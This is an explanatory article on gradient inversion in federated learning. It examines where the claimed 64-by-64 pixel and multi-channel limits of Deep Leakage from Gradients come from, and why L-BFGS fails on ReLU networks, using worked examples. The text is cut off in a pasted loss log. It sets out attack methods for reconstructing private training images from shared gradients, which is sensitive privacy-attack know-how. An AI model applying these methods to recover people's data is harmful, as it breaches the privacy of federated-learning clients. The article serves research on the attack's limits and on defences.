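# Limits of gradient reconstruction attacks on larger and multi-channel images

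## How does an attacker turn a shared gradient back into an image?

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from a gradient, the list of numbers that a training program computes to decide how to adjust a model. It matters because many organisations train models jointly by sharing gradients instead of data, assuming that a gradient reveals little about the data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can sometimes rebuild a training image from its gradient almost pixel for pixel. The paper reported success only on small images, up to 64 by 64 pixels, and researchers have since argued about how much of that limit comes from the method and how much from the gradient itself.

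### Federated learning and who sees the gradient

The usual setting is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. A central server sends the current model to some of its clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute how the model should change, and returns only that change. The server averages the changes, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

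The model is a neural network, which computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far that output is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry. In the simplest form of federated learning, the client sends the gradient itself. In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues recommended, the client takes several training steps and then sends the changed weights. If the client takes only one plain gradient step, sending the weights usually reveals the same information as sending the gradient, because the change in the weights is the gradient times a step size that the server usually knows.

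McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. They also noted that in a simple text model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected the summed gradients of an image network to be harder to attack, but they did not rule an attack out. More recently, a European Union (2025) briefing, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, warned against assuming that the data clients exchange is anonymous.

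The server is the obvious place for an attack because every client sends its gradients there. In systems without a server, participants send gradients directly to one another, so any participant can attack those whose gradients it receives.

How much an attacker can do depends on whether it follows the training protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows it, sending out the genuine model and trying to learn what it can from the gradients that clients return. An active server alters the model so that those gradients leak more. For example, it can set the weights of one layer so that a given neuron responds to a single image in a batch, which separates images that averaging would otherwise blend. Active attacks can reconstruct images more accurately, but a client can inspect the model it receives and may notice the tampering, whereas an honest-but-curious server leaves nothing to notice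 (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*). The attack of Zhu and colleagues needs only an honest-but-curious server, as do most of the attacks whose limits are in dispute.

### Gradient matching

The attacker has the model, which the server distributed, and the gradient *g* that the client sent back, but not the image *x* or its label *y*. The attacker can't directly invert a deep network's gradient computation, but can compute the gradient for any chosen image. Gradient matching therefore searches for an image whose gradient agrees with *g*.

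1. Fill a dummy image *x′* with random noise.
2. Run it through the model and compute its gradient with respect to the weights, *G(x′)*.
3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and the observed one.
4. Work out how the distance would change if each pixel of *x′* changed slightly.
5. Move every pixel a little in the direction that shrinks the distance, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, with *W* for the weights and ℓ for the loss, the attacker looks for the *x′* that minimises

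D(x′) = ‖G(x′) − g‖², where G(x′) = ∂ℓ(x′, y; W) / ∂W

Ordinary training holds the image fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move.

Step 4 is the expensive one. *G(x′)* is already a derivative, of the loss with respect to the weights, and the attacker now has to differentiate it again with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule,

∂D/∂x′ = 2 Jᵀ (G(x′) − g), where J = ∂G/∂x′ = ∂²ℓ / ∂W ∂x′

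The matrix *J* describes how each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel value. For a network with a million weights and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it would have about three billion entries. In practice, the software computes the required product without building the full matrix. It does this with a second backward pass (a sweep through the network from output to input), so each step of the attack takes one forward and two backward passes, as *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) describes.

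A model with a single weight illustrates the procedure. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by *w* = 1, the correct output is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient with respect to *w* is then *x*². A client whose private input is 2 sends a gradient of 4. The attacker guesses 3 and computes a dummy gradient of 9, so the squared distance between the two gradients is (9 − 4)² = 25. The slope of that distance with respect to the guess is 4 · 3 · (9 − 4) = 60. With a step size of 0.01, the guess moves from 3 to 2.4 and the squared distance falls from 25 to about 3.1. Further steps bring the guess to 2.

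This example uses plain downhill steps, but Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from its recent steps. Later attackers changed the optimiser and the distance measure, and added terms that favour natural-looking images. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) still uses the gradient matching objective and adds new constraints.

A client usually computes its gradient on a batch of several images and sends the average, so the attacker must search for all of them at once. A batch of one is the easiest case for the attacker, so a failure there is stronger evidence of the attack's limits than a failure on a larger batch.

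### Reading the label

The formula above assumes that the attacker knows the label *y*. Zhu and colleagues did not know it, so they searched for the image and label together. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) found in *iDLG* that the label of a single image can be determined from the last layer's gradient, without a search.

A classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. For example, if a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct, the derivatives are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the correct class can have a negative derivative, however badly the network performs.

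The client sends these derivatives indirectly, through the gradient of the last layer's weights. This gradient has one row per class, and each row is the class's derivative multiplied by the values that enter the layer. In many networks those values are never negative, so the row with negative entries is the one for the image's label.

In 1,000 runs with randomly initialised networks, Zhao and colleagues recovered every label this way. The joint search recovered 89.9% of labels on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 79.1% on faces. Fixing the label also tended to make the image search converge more easily. This form of the rule needs the gradient of a single example, but later methods recover the labels of a whole batch as long as no class occurs twice in it. Much of the later literature therefore treats the label as known. For example, the general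 algorithm in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restores the label first and then searches only for the image.

### The parts of an image network

A network receives an image as one or more grids of numbers, called input channels. A greyscale picture has one channel, a colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), and an MRI scan may have one for each contrast.

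Most image networks process these planes by convolution. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new plane, called a feature channel, which might respond to edges in one direction, for example. A layer usually produces many feature channels, and their number is the layer's width. With three input channels and 64 feature channels, a 3 by 3 layer has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, not counting any constant offsets. This number does not depend on the size of the image, because the layer uses the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer instead has a separate weight for every pair of input and output.

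Adding input channels tends to make reconstruction harder because the attacker has more unknown values to find. Feature channels, which are easily confused with input channels, tend to help the attacker because they add weights to the network and therefore entries to the observed gradient.

A layer can also skip positions as it slides. The distance it moves at each step is its stride, and a stride above 1 shrinks the image. The first layers of a vision network, called the stem, usually do this. In the standard version of ConvNeXt-T, a modern classifier, the stem cuts the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 becomes a grid of 56 by 56.

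An activation function between such layers makes the otherwise linear computation nonlinear. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Gradient matching differentiates twice, so the choice of activation function affects the attack. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with sigmoid in the image networks they attacked and also removed the strides.

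Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each feature channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, these statistics come from the current batch. In inference mode, the layer uses fixed stored values, normally running averages built up during training. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* how this difference affects an attacker. With fixed statistics, the layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another. In training mode, these two values depend on the unknown image, even when it is the only one in the batch, which complicates the relation between image and gradient. Published attacks assume different modes, so their results are often not directly comparable.

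### Measuring a reconstruction

Papers on gradient inversion mostly report one or more of three scores. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

*M* is the largest value a pixel can take. For pixels between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels, and 0.001 gives 30. A higher PSNR means a closer match to the original image. Because PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, a sharp picture of a face shifted a few pixels sideways can score poorly even though it is easy to recognise.

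SSIM, the structural similarity index, moves a small window over both images and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark inside it, giving identical images a score of 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a network trained on images and measures how much the resulting feature channels differ. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more similar, and identical images score 0.

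None of these numbers measures privacy. Valadi and colleagues obtained an SSIM of 0.343 for a reconstruction that showed only weak traces of the original's overall colour, and 0.387 for one with recognisable structure. In another of their experiments, on much smaller images, reconstructions with recognisable content scored 0.054. For this reason, they judged success partly by eye. In *SoK*, a review of 107 publications, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) conclude that similarity scores often understate the risk from approximate reconstructions.

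### Three causes of failure

When an attack produces noise instead of an image, the noise alone does not show why the attack failed. In the one-weight model above, the attack can fail in three ways, and each has a counterpart in real networks.

The optimiser may be poor. If the attacker uses a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the guess jumps from 3 to −3 and back forever. Each step goes in the downhill direction but is too long. A different step size or optimiser fixes this.

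The shape of the objective may keep the attacker from finding the image. At a guess of 0, the squared distance is 16, far from a match, but the slope is zero, so a method that only follows the slope never moves. In a real network, the attacker may start in a region that is nearly flat, or where following the slope downhill leads to something other than the true image. A more careful optimiser helps little there. The attacker needs a different starting point or a different measure of distance.

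The gradient may also fail to determine the image. An input of −2 produces the same gradient as an input of 2, which is 4, so an attacker cannot distinguish them by changing the optimiser or the distance. That requires outside knowledge, called a prior. For example, if the input is the brightness of a pixel, it cannot be negative, so it must be 2. For images, a prior may be as simple as the observation that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, or as detailed as a model trained on millions of photographs.

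The final distance gives a first clue to which of these happened. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the true image always has a distance of zero when the gradient is exact and the label is known, though other inputs may share the same gradient. So if the search stops well above zero, a better answer exists, and the optimiser or the shape of the objective kept the search from finding it. If the search reaches zero, to within the computer's precision, but the picture is still wrong, the gradient did not contain enough information to identify the true image.

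## Where does the 64 by 64 pixel limit come from?

The limit comes from one sentence near the end of the 2019 paper. In section 5.3, on defences, Zhu and colleagues write that in their experiments the attack "currently only works" for batches of up to 8 images and resolutions of up to 64 by 64 pixels. They don't report results for a range of image sizes, or say which images and network the limit refers to or what happened when they tried anything larger.

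The sentence supports advice for people who want to protect their data. Larger batches make the attack harder because the attacker has more values to solve for, and Zhu and colleagues reason that enlarging the training images should work the same way, although the network would need some changes. They plotted the attack's progress over 1,200 iterations for three other defences (adding noise to the gradient, storing it at lower precision and deleting its smallest entries), but not for enlarged images.

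Enlarging small images is a doubtful defence because it adds pixels without adding detail. An attacker who knows how the client enlarges its images can search for the small original and apply the same enlargement before computing each dummy gradient, so the number of unknowns doesn't increase. In *GRNN* (2021), an attack that uses a neural network to generate its dummy images recovered pictures enlarged from 32 to 64 pixels a side, even from batches of eight.

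None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Zhu and colleagues' submission asked about image size. One called the experiments "somewhat shallow", asked how the results vary with batch size, and suggested that large batches might be a good defence. In Section 5.3, Zhu and colleagues make the same suggestion and extend it to image resolution, so the sentence about the 64 by 64 pixel limit may have started as a reply to that reviewer.

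### The experiments behind the sentence

Zhu and colleagues attacked ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, modified as already described to use sigmoid instead of ReLU and no strides. Its weights were random, as they are before training. The images came from the MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and LFW (faces) datasets. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are 32 by 32. Only the original LFW photographs are larger, so the runs at 64 by 64 probably used faces, but the paper does not give the size of the LFW images used in the attack.

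On all four datasets, the mean squared error of the reconstructions stayed below 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An earlier attack, which trained a generative network to imitate the private data, had errors above 0.2. Zhu and colleagues describe their reconstructions as almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. The printed reconstructions are better evidence of this than the error bound, because an error of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of only about 15 decibels, at which an image can look very noisy.

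Zhu and colleagues give more evidence about batch size than about resolution. On CIFAR images and a smaller network, ResNet-20, the attack needed 270 iterations for one image, 602 for two, 1,173 for four and 2,711 for eight. This is between 270 and 339 iterations per image, so the total rose only a little faster than the batch size. These figures show no sign of a hard limit at eight images. The researchers had to update one dummy image at a time to get these results, because updating the whole batch at once converged too slowly. They attribute this to the *N*! different orders in which *N* images can appear, all equally correct.

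These runs also suggest that size alone may not explain the 64 by 64 limit. The attack had already recovered eight CIFAR images, which have 24,576 pixel values in total, twice the 12,288 in a 64 by 64 colour image, the supposed maximum. However, it did so on a different network and in eight separate pieces.

### Other researchers found lower limits

Usynin, Rueckert and colleagues (2022) reran the original attack in *Zen and the art of model adaptation*, and it did worse than the 2019 paper had reported. On images larger than 32 by 32, it never converged or produced even a partial reconstruction. It also failed on every batch larger than two.

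Their set-up differed in several ways. Most of their experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, or the deeper AlexNet, and most kept ReLU. They found that the attack failed more often on ReLU networks than on otherwise identical networks with smooth activation functions. They also stopped after 300 iterations, whereas Zhu and colleagues give 1,200 as their setting for images. Iteration counts are hard to compare between papers because one call to L-BFGS can take up to 20 internal steps, and authors don't always say whether they are counting calls or steps. But if the two counts mean the same thing, 300 iterations would have been just enough for one image in the 2019 experiments and too few for two.

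In *GRNN*'s comparison runs, the 2019 attack worked on batches of up to eight MNIST digits, but only on one image at a time from CIFAR-100 or LFW.

The limit fell to 32 by 32 when someone else ran the same algorithm on another network. This suggests that it depends heavily on the network, the activation function and when the attacker gives up, rather than being a property of gradients. These experiments do not rule out an effect of image size, because none of them changed the size while holding everything else fixed.

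### The claim about several channels

The claim that the attack fails on images with several input channels has a separate origin and weaker support. It does not come from the 2019 paper, in which Zhu and colleagues recovered colour images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and LFW. They observed only that monochrome images with a clean background (MNIST) were the easiest to recover, and that complex images such as faces took more iterations.

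The closest thing to a primary source is *Zen and the art of model adaptation*, in which Usynin and colleagues write that the attack performs better on single-channel images than on three-channel ones. On LeNet, it needed 31 iterations to recover greyscale digits from MNIST and 84 to recover small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. On AlexNet it failed on both, and the remaining mismatch between the gradients was larger for the digits (35,112) than for the photographs (30,753).

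Besides having more channels, a CIFAR-10 image has more pixels than an MNIST digit and shows a real scene instead of a pen stroke on a plain background. A cleaner experiment would attack the same photographs in colour and in greyscale, on networks that differ only in their first layer. There seems to be no published test of this kind for the 2019 attack, and no published case in which extra input channels alone made it fail.

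Two other results in the same paper may have contributed to the claim. Usynin and colleagues report poor reconstructions of multi-channel medical images, but they used a different attack for these, which decodes the outputs of one of the network's layers instead of using gradients. They attribute the poor results to inaccurate models; the one for pathology images classified only 35.1% of them correctly. They also found that the gradient attack succeeded on LeNet-like networks with 64 or 128 feature channels and failed on those with 16 or 256. Readers may have mistaken feature channels for input channels.

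Yaqiong Mu (2023), in a later paper also titled *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, argues that colour helps the attacker. Mu attacked LeNet using colour photographs of cats and dogs, and the reconstructions that failed to converge fully were mostly of pictures with large, nearly white areas. Mu explains this by saying that a richly coloured image puts more information into the gradient. This seems to conflict with the 2019 observation that images with clean backgrounds are easiest to reconstruct, and neither paper tests its explanation directly. All of Mu's photographs have three channels, so the finding concerns how varied the colours are, not the number of channels.

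### The same optimiser at 128 by 128

*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* includes a table of the image sizes that attacks had reached by 2022. These are the entries that bear on the limit:

| Attack | Image size | Network | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 64 × 64 | LeNet | L-BFGS |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32 × 32 | LeNet | L-BFGS |
| Wei and colleagues (CPL) | 128 × 128 | LeNet | L-BFGS |
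| Four other attacks | 224 × 224 | ResNet | Adam or AdamW |

According to the survey, 224 by 224 pixels was the largest image size recovered up to that point. All four attacks that reached it used Adam or its variant AdamW instead of L-BFGS.

Zhao and colleagues shrank their face images to 32 by 32 to make the runs faster, so the size in the table's second row is not a limit. The first row lists LeNet, but the 2019 paper describes its image experiments as attacks on ResNets. LeNet may have got into the table because Zhao and colleagues used it and said they were following the earlier paper's settings.

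The third row, CPL (Client Privacy Leakage), matters most here. Wei and colleagues published this attack in 2020. It kept L-BFGS and the squared distance between gradients, and still recovered faces with four times as many pixels as the 2019 limit. According to git-disl's *Codes for CPL attacks*, the developers' own page, the attack starts from a repeating pattern or a single flat colour instead of random noise, and infers the label from the gradient. The developers say these starting images make the attack much faster.

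Wei and colleagues justify the choice of starting image with a bound, which the survey reproduces:

f(x_T) − f(x\*) ≤ 2L ‖x₀ − x\*‖² / T

Here *f* is the distance the attacker minimises, *x*₀ is the starting image, *x*\* is the best solution and *x*_T is the image after *T* steps. The constant *L* limits how abruptly *f* can change. The closer the starting image is to the solution, the fewer steps the bound requires. One way image size could matter is through the term ‖x₀ − x\*‖², which sums the squared error over all pixels. If the starting image is equally wrong at every pixel, going from 64 by 64 to 128 by 128 quadruples this term. Halving the error per pixel would cancel the increase.

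Bounds of this form normally assume an objective with a single valley, which gradient matching does not have in general, so this bound is better read as motivation than as a guarantee. Even without it, the result at 128 by 128 suggests that the search caused the earlier failure. If a different start is enough to get past 64 by 64, then the gradient of a larger image can still hold the information needed to recover it, at least for faces on LeNet.

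### How the figure changed in the retelling

Zhu and colleagues qualified their sentence with "according to our experiments" and "currently", but most later descriptions omit both qualifiers. For example, CPL's developers write on git-disl's page that the 2019 paper "claims" images larger than 64 by 64 pixels are impossible to reconstruct, although the paper makes no such claim.

Other papers give a smaller limit or no number at all. In *Beyond Gradients*, Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2022) describe the 2019 attack as limited to very shallow models and images like those in MNIST or CIFAR-10. They say that L-BFGS fails to converge beyond those limits because the second derivatives of functions such as ReLU carry no useful information. That explanation may hold for ReLU networks, but it cannot account for the limit Zhu and colleagues met, because they had already replaced ReLU with sigmoid.

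*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) gives no number and states only that the 2019 method cannot scale up to high-resolution images or to larger models with ReLU. As late as 2024, *High-Fidelity Gradient Inversion in Distributed Learning* described the method as feasible only when the model, batch and resolution are small. These descriptions of the 2019 method are defensible, but they do not apply to gradient inversion in general, for which Valadi and colleagues cite several successful reconstructions of high-resolution images.

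Mu's paper is one of the few that base reports of trouble with larger images on the author's own runs. On the cat and dog photographs, the mean squared error of one reconstruction fell from about 106 after 20 iterations to about 3 after 200, on a pixel scale that Mu does not specify. With high-resolution images, Mu found the attack unstable and very slow to converge, and the restored pictures were poor, which fits the general complaint that the method stalls as images grow. But Mu gives no sizes for the images that failed, so they could be smaller or larger than 64 by 64.

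## Why does L-BFGS stall or diverge when it inverts gradients?

L-BFGS chooses each step from an estimate of the matching distance's curvature. In gradient matching that estimate is often wrong, because the distance curves downward in places and, in networks with ReLU, is discontinuous. The version of L-BFGS behind the 2019 results also had no safeguard against overlong steps. A bad estimate could move the dummy image far from the solution, so that the search diverged, or onto a flat region, where the search had no slope to follow and stalled. Steadier optimisers also fail on some networks, so L-BFGS is only part of the explanation.

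### How L-BFGS chooses a step

Plain gradient descent, the downhill search from the one-weight example, ignores curvature, so a step size that works where the distance curves gently is far too long where it curves sharply. Newton's method corrects for this by dividing the slope by the curvature. With a single unknown, the step is −D′/D″, where D′ is the slope of the distance and D″ is its curvature. If the distance is an upward-opening parabola, this step lands exactly on the minimum.

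With many unknowns, the curvature is a matrix, called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of pixel values. For a 64 by 64 colour image, the Hessian has about 151 million entries. Calculating them and solving the resulting equations at every step would take far too much computation. A quasi-Newton method instead estimates the curvature from the slopes it already computes. L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) is a quasi-Newton method that needs little memory.

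After each step, L-BFGS records two lists of numbers, each as long as the image. One is the step itself, *s*, meaning the new image minus the old one. The other is the change in slope between the two images, for which the standard symbol is *y* (no relation to the label *y*). If a short step changes the slope a lot, the distance curves sharply in that direction. The estimated curvature matrix *B* therefore has to reproduce the change that the step actually caused:

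B s = y

This is the secant condition. With a single unknown, it makes the estimated curvature *y*/*s*.

The estimate is useful only if *s·y*, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, is positive. This means the slope increased along the step, as it does when crossing a valley floor. If *s·y* is negative, the distance curves downward along the step, as it does near the top of a hill, and dividing by this negative curvature turns a downhill direction into an uphill one. If *s·y* is positive for every stored pair, the direction L-BFGS computes always points downhill.

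L-BFGS never writes out *B* or its inverse. It works out the direction from the stored pairs by a procedure called the two-loop recursion:

1. Start with *q* = −∇D, the direction of steepest descent, where ∇D lists the slope for each pixel.
2. Go through the pairs from newest to oldest. For each pair *i*, compute aᵢ = (sᵢ·q)/(sᵢ·yᵢ) and subtract aᵢyᵢ from *q*.
3. Multiply *q* by (s·y)/(y·y) for the newest pair. This one number sets the overall scale of the step.
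4. Go through the pairs again from oldest to newest. For each, compute bᵢ = (yᵢ·q)/(sᵢ·yᵢ) and add (aᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ to *q*.

The final value of *q* is the direction of the next step. For the 64 by 64 colour image, storing 100 pairs takes about 2.5 million numbers, instead of 151 million for the full matrix.

A line search then decides how far to move in that direction. It usually applies the strong Wolfe conditions, which accept a step only if the distance has fallen by enough and the slope along the direction has become clearly flatter. The second condition also guarantees a good pair, because a downhill slope is negative and flattening it increases its value, which makes *s·y* positive. On a smooth function, a line search therefore prevents both overlong steps and bad pairs.

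### What PyTorch does by default

Zhu and colleagues ran their attack in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They set the learning rate to 1, the history to 100 pairs and the maximum to 20 iterations per call, which are all PyTorch's defaults. The example code that Zhu, Liu and Han published on GitHub calls L-BFGS with no options, so it runs without a line search. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.lbfgs* includes the strong Wolfe line search but does not use it by default.

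Without a line search, PyTorch's L-BFGS limits the length of only the first step, in which the absolute changes to all the pixels add up to at most 1. Every later step moves the full length of the computed direction (at a learning rate of 1). PyTorch computes the distance at the new point only to decide whether to stop, so it never undoes a step that increased the distance.

PyTorch stores a pair only if *s·y* is greater than 10⁻¹⁰. Otherwise it drops the pair and computes the direction from the older ones. This keeps bad curvature out of the estimate, but the search then continues with an outdated estimate or none. If no pairs are stored yet, the step is −∇D at full length, so a steeper slope gives a longer step.

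The code also ends a call early if the search appears to have converged, for example when no pixel has a slope above 10⁻⁷ or when a step changes the distance by less than 10⁻⁹. These thresholds are fixed, whatever the size of the distance.

### How ReLU makes the distance jump

The gradient entry for a weight that feeds a ReLU unit is the product of three numbers: the weight's input, the derivative of ReLU, and the error signal from the later layers. The derivative of ReLU is 0 while the unit is off and 1 while it is on.

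When a small change to the dummy image switches the unit on, the unit's output rises gradually from zero, so the network's prediction changes smoothly. But the derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient entry jumps from zero to the product of the other two numbers. The entries for weights in earlier layers can jump as well, because part of their error signal passes through the same unit. The matching distance measures how far all these entries are from the fixed values the client sent, so it jumps too.

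*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the resulting landscape for a closely related problem, in which the loss contains derivatives with respect to the input and is minimized by adjusting the weights. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides. Within each region, the same units are on, and the network's scores (before they become probabilities) are a linear function of the input plus a constant. At the border between two regions, the network's derivatives change abruptly, so any loss that contains those derivatives has a jump. Gradient matching instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights and adjusts the input, but the jumps also come from ReLU units turning on or off.

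Etmann argues that such jumps matter little in ordinary training, because averaging over a batch of examples smooths the loss. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports no problems in its experiments that could be attributed to them. It suggests this may be because a single update changes few units, which would keep the loss nearly continuous from one step to the next.

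Both arguments are weaker for an L-BFGS attack. An attacker who matches the gradient of one image has no batch to average over, although the distance sums contributions from many weights, so one unit's jump may be small next to the total. A full-length L-BFGS step may also switch many units at once. The recorded change in slope, *y*, then combines the real curvature with the effects of those switches, and the secant condition treats all of it as curvature. Adam avoids this error because it doesn't estimate curvature. It divides each pixel's step by the recent size of that pixel's slope, so a pixel usually moves by about the learning rate, however steep the slope.

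### An example with one unit

A model with one ReLU unit is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts max(0, *wx* + *b*), with *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, and its loss is half the squared error. The client's private input is 3 and the target is 1, so the prediction is 2 and the error is 1. The gradient is 3 for *w* (the error times the input) and 1 for *b* (the error).

If the attacker guesses an *x* below 1, the unit is off and both entries of the dummy gradient are zero. The distance is then 3² + 1² = 10, whatever the guess. For a guess above 1, the error is *x* − 2, and the entries are *x*(*x* − 2) and *x* − 2. The distance and its slope and curvature work out as

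D(x) = (x − 3)² · ((x + 1)² + 1)

D′(x) = 2(x − 3)(2x² − 1)

D″(x) = 12x² − 24x − 2

| Guess x | Distance D | Slope D′ | Curvature D″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Just above 1 | 20 | −4 | −14 |
| 1.5 | 16.3 | −10.5 | −11 |
| 2 | 10 | −14 | −2 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 | −11.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

The distance is flat at 10, jumps to 20 when the unit switches on, and then falls to zero at the true input. The curve is concave until about *x* = 2.08 and convex after that. An attacker who starts below *x* = 1 never moves, because the slope there is zero.

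An attacker who starts at 1.5 is on the right side of the jump, with a clear slope towards the answer. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.02 moves the guess to 1.71, then 1.96, then 2.24, and after ten steps the guess is within 0.002 of 3.

Newton's method also fails from this starting point. Its step is −(−10.5)/(−11), or about −0.95, which takes the guess to 0.55. The negative curvature reverses the step's direction and puts the guess on the flat part, where the search stops. The distance still falls from 16.3 to 10, so an attacker who checked only whether each step lowered the distance would accept this one.

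The test on *s·y* is meant to prevent such reversals. Between 1.5 and 2, the step is 0.5 and the slope changes from −10.5 to −14, so *s·y* = 0.5 × (−3.5) = −1.75. Because this product is negative, L-BFGS must discard the pair.

Without a line search, discarding bad pairs doesn't make the search safe. With PyTorch's defaults, the first step from 1.5 has length 1 and reaches 2.5, where the distance is 3.3. The slope changes from −10.5 to −11.5, so *s·y* is −1 and PyTorch drops the pair. With no stored pairs, it then takes a step as long as the slope, 11.5, and lands at 14, where the distance is 27,346. A line search would have rejected that step. Here the search recovers, because the jump to 14 produces a usable pair that brings the guess back to about 2.5, and some steps later it reaches 3. But this problem has only one dimension, so one good pair describes all of its curvature. An image has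 thousands of dimensions, and each pair describes the curvature along only one direction.

ReLU causes the jump and the flat part, but not the downward bend. If the unit has no ReLU and predicts *x* − 1, the formula for D above holds for every *x*. The curve is then smooth, but it still bends downward between about −0.08 and 2.08. It also has a false valley at *x* = −0.71, where the distance is 14.9. Gradient descent with small steps ends up there from any starting point below 0.71. The bend and the false valley arise because the gradient multiplies the error by the input, and both depend on the guess.

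The convergence bound for CPL, the L-BFGS attack that recovered faces at 128 by 128, assumes a single valley. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defends this assumption by comparing the dummy image to a network layer with no activation function. But the earlier example still has two valleys when the ReLU, its only activation function, is removed.

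### Is ReLU's second derivative to blame?

ReLU's second derivative is zero away from the corner, but this doesn't mean that L-BFGS must fail. The usual explanation for its failure, which Usynin and colleagues share, is that this derivative carries no useful information.

L-BFGS, like Adam, receives the distance and its slope. It estimates curvature from changes in the slope and never computes ReLU's second derivative for that purpose. That second derivative does enter the calculation of the slope, but the slope still carries information when it is zero, since Adam uses the same slope and often succeeds on ReLU networks.

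The slope still carries information about the private input because ReLU's second derivative affects only part of it. In Etmann's formulas for differentiating a network twice, the result at each layer is the sum of a term containing the activation function's second derivative and a term containing its first derivative. With ReLU, only the first-derivative term remains. In the one-unit example, ReLU's second derivative is zero at every guess above 1, yet the slope there is as steep as −14 and leads to the private input.

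The corner in ReLU is also not much of a practical problem. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) examines gradient matching as a way to compress training sets. It notes that PyTorch and similar libraries use a fixed convention for ReLU's second derivative, which makes gradient matching well defined in practice.

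The software leaves out the jump when it computes derivatives. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) compares the exact derivatives of a small network with those that software computes automatically. The first derivatives agree, but the mixed derivatives, which measure how the effect of a weight changes with the input, differ. The exact version has an infinitely narrow spike wherever a unit switches, and the automatic version has no spike. The matrix *J* in gradient matching consists of mixed derivatives of this kind, but the missing spikes have a different effect there. In the physics problems, the loss adds up many points, and the missing spikes make its computed gradient wrong. In gradient matching, the computed slope is correct on either side of a jump but doesn't indicate that a jump is near. In the one-unit example, the slope is 0 to the left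 of 1 and −4 to the right, and the rise of 10 at 1 cannot be inferred from either value.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the best-known Adam attack, gives a more accurate explanation. The matching distance contains first derivatives of the loss, so its slope contains second derivatives and its curvature contains third derivatives. L-BFGS has to approximate the third derivatives, which is hard in a ReLU network because the higher derivatives are discontinuous. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) gives the same reason for the move to Adam. This is a real weakness of L-BFGS on ReLU networks, but it can't explain failures on smooth networks. The downward bend in the example without ReLU shows that those can occur too.

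Wei and colleagues point to a different problem with ReLU, the loss of information. A unit that is off passes no error signal to its weights, so their gradient entries are zero and contain no information about the image. In the one-unit example, a client sends two zeros for any private input below 1, so no optimiser could distinguish 0.2 from 0.9. They conclude that ReLU naturally prevents full reconstruction. They found that networks with leaky ReLU, which has a gentle slope in place of the flat part, were vulnerable. Their conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since Geiping and colleagues reconstructed images from ReLU networks. In a wide network, many units stay on for any given image, and their gradient entries may contain enough information to reconstruct it.

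### A loss stuck at 213.8976

A public log shows what divergence looks like in practice. Ligeng Zhu, the lead author of the 2019 paper, posted a short version of the attack on GitHub under the username Lyken17. In the comments below it, a user wrote that the loss (the matching distance) blew up after a few dozen iterations on every run, and pasted these values from one of them:

| Iteration | Matching distance |
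|---|---|
| 0 | 117.4059 |
| 10 | 4.3706 |
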